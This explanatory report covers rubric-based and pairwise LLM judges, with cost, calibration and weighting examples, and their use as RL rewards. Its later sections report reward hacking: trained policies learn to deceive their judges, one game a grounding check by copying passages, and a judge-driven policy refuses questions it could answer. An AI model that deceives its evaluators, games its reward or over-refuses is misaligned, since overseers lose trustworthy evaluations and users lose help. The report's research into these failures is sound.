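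The total score is calculated from the recorded verdicts by simple arithmetic, so this part of the explanation is faithful. An auditor can see which check made a response lose its lead, and can try other weights without running the judge again. It is still uncertain whether the judge reached each "yes" or "no" for the reason it gives. Rao and Callison-Burch describe such explanations as rationalizations after the fact and don't consider them a substitute for human review.

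Separate verdicts also let an auditor find which criteria a judge applies badly. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 chatbot conversations that a language model had written and labelled. The judge classified response length correctly in 81 percent of them, but it found 70 percent of the responses labelled too short and only 14 percent of those labelled too long. The support team would probably miss most overlong answers if it relied on this judge to catch them, and a total score would hide the problem. A program that counts words is a better choice for this criterion.

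A list of failed criteria can also help improve a model's instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small Llama model write peer reviews of ten papers and graded them with a ten-point checklist. With a vague one-line instruction, the reviews scored 0.47. Another model then rewrote the instruction using the failed checks, and new reviews scored 0.85, about the same as with instructions written by an expert. Some of this gain may come from fitting the instruction to the way one judge scores, since the gain was smaller with a different judge, from 0.58 to 0.74.

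### Rubric evaluators in current use

Microsoft updated the rubric evaluators in Foundry, its platform for building AI agents, in November 2026. A developer can have a judge rate each criterion from 1 to 5, with optional weights from 1 to 10, or use a checklist in which every applicable check must pass. An example in Microsoft's *Rubric evaluators (preview)* shows why the choice matters. A restaurant allows parties of up to eight, but its booking agent accepts a table for twelve. The judge gives these ratings:

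| Criterion | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes what the user wants | 9 | 3 |
| Uses the booking tool correctly | 6 | 1 |
| Enforces the restaurant's rules | 5 | 1 |
| Collects the necessary information | 4 | 2 |
| Communicates clearly | 2 | 2 |
| Other aspects of quality | 5 | 1 |

The weighted average is 55/31, or 1.77. Dividing by 5 gives 0.35, which is below the default pass mark of 0.5. The agent fails here because the judge also marked it down on the other criteria. If it had received a 5 on everything except the restaurant's rules, it would have scored 0.87 and passed despite the forbidden booking. With a checklist, breaking the rule would be enough to fail the agent.

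The same problem can arise when a response is wrong but well presented. Jiang and colleagues describe a comparison of two answers about the difference between birding and bird watching. A rival system's judge scored them using a rubric that included conciseness, organization and neutral tone. The judge identified one answer as inaccurate but still gave it the higher total score.

Weights are also awkward to set. Microsoft reports that choosing them for 10 to 20 criteria slowed teams down before their first test, and that a weight's effect changes when another criterion doesn't apply. In the restaurant example, recognizing what the user wants makes up 29 percent of the total weight. If the restaurant's rules are irrelevant to a request, their weight drops out and that share rises to 35 percent.

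Foundry also lets developers turn a single complaint into a test. If a reviewer notes that an answer about refunds left out the 30-day deadline, the developer can attach that requirement to the case and check whether the next version of the agent mentions the deadline.

Developers can change a rubric grader's criteria even if it doesn't give reasons. Microsoft's *Use rubrics in tests* describes a grader that returns only a grade from 1 to 5, to keep costs low. Kim and Qardahji, in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, present a model that applies written criteria but, like the models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, returns only probabilities. It cost $0.12 per 1,000 calls, compared with $0.70 to $34.39 for twelve chat models. When the team repeated 942 checks, the model's verdict changed on 1.8 percent of them, compared with 3.5 percent for GPT-5.5.

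Kim and Qardahji warn that the probability is not the chance that the verdict is right. By default, a response needs a probability of at least 0.75 to pass. Verdicts within 0.15 of that cutoff were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the rest. A developer can send these borderline cases to a human reviewer, but the reviewer will have no written reasons to start from.

### Who chooses the criteria and weights

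Foundry can generate a rubric from an agent's instructions. As a rule of thumb, the generator gives exactly one criterion a weight of 8 to 10 and all others a weight of 1 to 6. Developers can change the generated rubric. If nobody does, one model sets the criteria and their weights, and another applies them. Microsoft advises developers to test a rubric on a small sample and compare the scores with their own judgement. Jaloza (2026), in *Continuous improvement of agents and the evolution of evaluations*, similarly recommends that experts in the field refine reusable rubrics.

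Even with fixed criteria, the choice of judge affects the score. Rao and Callison-Burch used rubrics that AI researchers had written for 65 research questions. Reports from OpenAI's research agent averaged 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. With a pass mark of 0.7, the agent's average would have failed under Claude and passed under Gemini. The judges disagreed on 28 percent of criteria about critical analysis, but only 14 to 15 percent of those about listing items or going into depth. A team that changes judges needs to recheck its pass mark.

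Some words also mean different things to different users. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the example of "respectfulness", which in Japanese and Korean depends partly on the speakers' relationship and the level of formality that suits it. A company that translates its English support rubric word for word may not get the same standard in each language.

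Weights involve similar choices. If the support team gave length a weight of 6, the correct fix 3 and the next step 1, a short wrong answer with a next step would score 0.7, while a long correct answer with a next step would score only 0.4. Shan and Shao warn that such choices can hide whose values dominate, while the finished rubric looks like an objective standard. At least in this example, customers who got the wrong fix could point to the weight that caused it if the company let them see the rubric.

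## Training runs that use each kind of scorer as the reward

A policy learns from its grader's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts, so high benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee that training with the grader will produce a good policy.

### Why an accurate grader may be a poor teacher

A benchmark pair only tests whether the better response gets the higher score, but in training the sizes of the gaps matter too. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, so a group of equal scores provides no learning signal. Nearly equal scores can be worse, because the usual version of GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven responses score 0.990 and the eighth scores 0.991, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if the others had scored 0.1 and it had scored 0.9, so a difference that may be noise has as much influence as a large difference in quality.

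In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) used four automatic checkers as rewards for a model that answers medical questions. The checkers test whether the evidence supports a claim. Whether the model could learn from a checker depended on how the checker's outputs were distributed during training, not on its accuracy on held-out data.

A grader also has to stay accurate as the policy changes. A benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training produces more and more of whatever scores well. Suppose the starting model writes a certain kind of bad response once in 1,000 attempts, and the grader mistakenly gives it a score of 1 and everything else 0. This error would barely change the grader's benchmark score. But the optimal policy in RLHF multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r / β) and renormalizes. With a drift penalty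 β of 0.2, the bad response makes up 13 percent of the policy's output, and with β at 0.1 it makes up 96 percent. Researchers call this over-optimization, where the reward keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls.

### Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards

*RRC* compares several ways of turning a pairwise judge's verdicts into a reward for each response. The team trained scalar reward models and pairwise generative judges from the same Llama models on about 40,000 human preferences. The judges were clearly better at picking the better response on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but at first they had little advantage as rewards. In those first runs, the reward was the probability that the judge preferred a response to a reference response from the same policy. Written reasoning pushes such probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the reward hardly reflected how much better one response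 was.

In the team's alternative, Ranking-based Reward Construction, the judge compares every pair in a group of eight responses, and each response gets 0.1 points for every other response it beats.

Cycles would cause ties under this rule. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair, and A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each response has one win, so all three would get the same reward. To prevent this, the team accepts verdicts in order of margin, starting with the largest, and discards any that would complete a cycle. Here it discards C's win over A, and the rewards become 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C.

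Another version compares each response with eight fixed responses from a reference model, called anchors, and counts wins against those.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy that reasons before it answers and was trained with graders of the same size. AlpacaEval2 measures how often a language model prefers the policy's responses to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. On WildBench, a language model scores each response separately. MATH-500 consists of math problems with known answers.

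| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of beating a reference response | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins against the other responses | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 hours |
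| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 hours |

Counting wins worked better than using probabilities, even on math problems, so the gains can't come only from matching the preferences of the language models that graded the chat benchmarks. Extra computation doesn't explain them either. In a test with smaller judges, the probability method used as many judge calls as win counting did. It scored 30.1 or 32.8 on AlpacaEval2, depending on how the verdicts were combined, while win counting scored 35.8 and 36.4.

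The comparison with scalar models is harder to interpret because the generative judges learned from the annotators' written explanations, while the scalar models learned only from their preferences. The experiments also lack a run that converts scalar scores into ranks, so that the highest of eight scores receives a reward of 0.7 and the lowest receives 0. Such a run would show how much of the benefit comes from ranking and how much from the generative judge.

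The paper argues that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another. But whenever the verdicts form a complete ranking, the eight rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7, even if the responses are almost equally good. Anchors should reflect the size of the difference better, because two similar responses will beat about the same number of them. But if the policy improved enough to beat all eight anchors every time, its responses would all get the same reward and it would stop learning.

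With eight responses and eight anchors, the judge makes 64 comparisons instead of 28, even though anchors are also meant to reduce the number of comparisons. Training with anchors was still faster, which the number of comparisons can't explain. The team kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score from each run, so the table would not show whether a policy got worse later.

The team didn't train a policy with a pointwise generative judge, but it did measure how such a judge's scores cluster. After the judge wrote its reasons, its probability for a positive label was at most 0.1 for 42.3 percent of responses, at least 0.9 for 46.0 percent, and in between for only 11.7 percent. Eight good responses to a prompt could easily all score above 0.9, and GRPO would then magnify the small differences between them.

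### A single rating or a rubric

A pointwise judge may give a more useful reward if it is told what to look for. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rubrics as Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one run, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without a reference answer or rubric. In another, it was also given a reference answer. In others, it used a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria that a language model had written for that question from the reference answer.

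The judge either checked each rubric criterion separately, with a formula adding up the results, or read the whole rubric and gave a single rating. The second method worked best. Compared with a rating without a rubric or reference answer, it raised scores by up to 31 percent on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics specific to each question.

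A further experiment trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge saw besides the question and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

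The difference between 32.0 and 31.7 percent is too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperformed ratings based on a reference answer. Most of the improvement came from giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric, and combining the two added about 4 points.

HealthBench may also make the rubric methods look better than they are, since it uses rubrics itself and GPT-4o-mini graded responses both in training and in the final evaluation. A policy could have raised its score by learning that judge's biases. The GPQA-Diamond result is smaller but more convincing, because the benchmark's questions have fixed answers.

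A later paper, *RAR^2* (2026), instead used blind comparisons by experts to test a new version of the method that accounts for the reliability of rubric grading. On 100 HealthBench questions, experts preferred the policy trained with the new version 72 times and the one trained with the original 9 times. On another benchmark, the result was 79 to 18. These comparisons show the new version is better than the old one, but they don't test rubrics against single ratings. Rubric scores still vary between runs. When GPT-6 Astra graded the same 100 responses four times, the total score changed for 24 of them.

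### When a bare number is enough

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small Qwen model on math problems without rubrics or written reasons. The reward was a judge's probability that the final answer was correct. The judge, a 26-billion-parameter model from their company, FuturixAI, didn't see the correct answer and wrote no text. Before training, they calibrated its probabilities on 1,024 labelled responses from other models.

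After 100 training steps, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, almost the same as the 76.9 percent it reached with an answer key as the reward. With random rewards, it gained only 0.65 points. This control matters because earlier research found that Qwen models can improve even with random rewards.

The judge was less reliable on problems that the starting model mostly failed. Its scores there averaged 0.28, although only 17 percent of the answers were correct. If an answer key scores these problems instead and every attempt in a group fails, all of them get 0 and the policy learns nothing from that group. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore tried giving failed attempts partial credit, equal to half the share of steps before the first error. A four-step solution that goes wrong in step 3 gets 0.25. Adding this credit to the answer key raised accuracy from 75.3 to 75.7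 percent, a difference well within the noise.

They also compared their judge with an ordinary language model judge built on the same network. Their judge's calibration error on the policy's own answers was about half as large (0.074 compared with 0.141), but they found only partial support for their prediction that it would also train a better policy.

### Judges with and without reasoning

Some leading developers now use generative judges for open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-V4 was trained with a rubric-following generative judge instead of a scalar reward model. For Kimi K3, a judge writes a rubric and then ranks responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

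*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Yale and Meta, is the most detailed test of such judges as rewards. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some learned to give the score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then to match its scores through reinforcement learning. Each judge's scores then served as the reward for training policies for up to 1,200 steps, and the reference judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

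The judges without reasoning were language models that output a digit, not scalar reward models. But the two were similar in practice, because the reward was the average of the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities.

Nearly every policy eventually scored close to 9 with the judge used to train it. The reference judge's scores varied much more across policies. In the table, an agreement of 100 means a judge matched the reference judge perfectly on a fixed test set, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

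| Judge used as the reward | Parameters | Agreement | Reference judge's scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 14 billion | 87.8 | Fell |
| No reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 14 billion | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning, but no imitation of the reference judge | 8 billion | 86.0 | Fell |
| Reasoning that imitates the reference judge | 4 billion | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
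| Reasoning that imitates the reference judge | 8 billion | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The judge with the highest agreement produced policies whose scores collapsed, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement produced high-scoring ones. Agreement on a fixed test set was therefore a poor guide to training results. Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Policies scored highest when trained with a judge that averaged about 980 tokens of reasoning, lower with one that averaged 200, and lowest with one that averaged 43.

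However, when Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the highest-scoring policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing what users asked. Other evaluations also failed to detect this. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, slightly above DeepSeek-R1.

The experiment therefore shows that training with reasoning judges can produce policies that a stronger judge scores highly, but not that the policies' responses are better. The small judges may have learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, in which case both would often overrate the same responses. This would also explain why reasoning without imitation didn't produce high scores.

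The length of a run matters for such failures. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign that their policy was exploiting its reward, but their runs lasted only 100 steps, and their reward had a clearer target.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues used pairwise judges and rewarded each response with its share of wins against the others in its group. The policy trained with a reasoning judge again did better under the reference judge, while the one trained with a non-reasoning judge collapsed. The first policy scored 86.2 percent on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard v2, almost level with OpenAI's o3, but its responses showed the same kind of failure as before. Pairwise training also took about six times as long on the same hardware.

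### Checks from outside the reward

Failures are easier to measure on questions with known answers. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a model that answers questions from retrieved passages and is rewarded when the passages support its sentences. A sentence copied from a passage passes this check even if it doesn't answer the question. During training, the reward rose to 98.9 percent, but exact matches with the reference answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6 percent. The share of copied text nearly doubled, and answers shrank from 74 to 14 words.

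Independent answers are most useful if the auditor counts each kind of mistake separately. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) used judges to supply the reward for training policies to answer factual questions or decline. With Qwen3.5 as the judge at its default cutoff, one policy adopted wrong answers on 19.4% of training questions but almost never refused a new question it could answer. With the strictest cutoff, the policy adopted wrong answers on only 0.8% of training questions but refused to give an answer it knew on 23.3% of new questions. A developer who counted only wrong answers would miss the increase in refusals.

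An audit should also count missing scores. A scalar reward model always returns a number, but a generative judge may end its output in the wrong format or never reach a verdict. The reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues failed in these ways in 5 to 10 percent of outputs before reinforcement learning and in less than 1 percent afterwards.

Suppose a judge scores only 60 of 100 responses, and those scores average 0.8. Counting the other 40 as zeros would lower the average to 0.48. If long or confusing responses make the judge fail, the policy may produce more of them during training, and the average of the remaining scores can rise while the policy gets worse. The developer should therefore report the number of missing scores at each checkpoint and read some of the unscored responses.

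### Do written reasons reveal a failing run sooner?

None of these studies tests whether a judge's written reasons help anyone notice a failing run sooner. In the Yale and Meta experiments, the reference judge's scores revealed the failures of the policies trained without reasoning, and people discovered the other failures by reading the policies' responses. Liu and colleagues also show a judgement in which GPT-4.1's reasons reveal how a response misled it. A reviewer who read such judgements during training might have noticed the problem, but the researchers didn't measure this. The Alibaba team that rewarded judges for human-like reasons trained a better creative-writing policy, but measured only the result.

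A fairly simple test could show whether a judge's reasons help reviewers recognize failing runs. Researchers could save responses and verdicts at regular intervals from runs that later failed and from runs that didn't. One group of reviewers would see the responses and scores, and another would also see the judge's reasons. The researchers could then compare how early each group recognized the failing runs and how often it raised false alarms. Both groups should have the same amount of time, because reading the reasons leaves less time for the responses.
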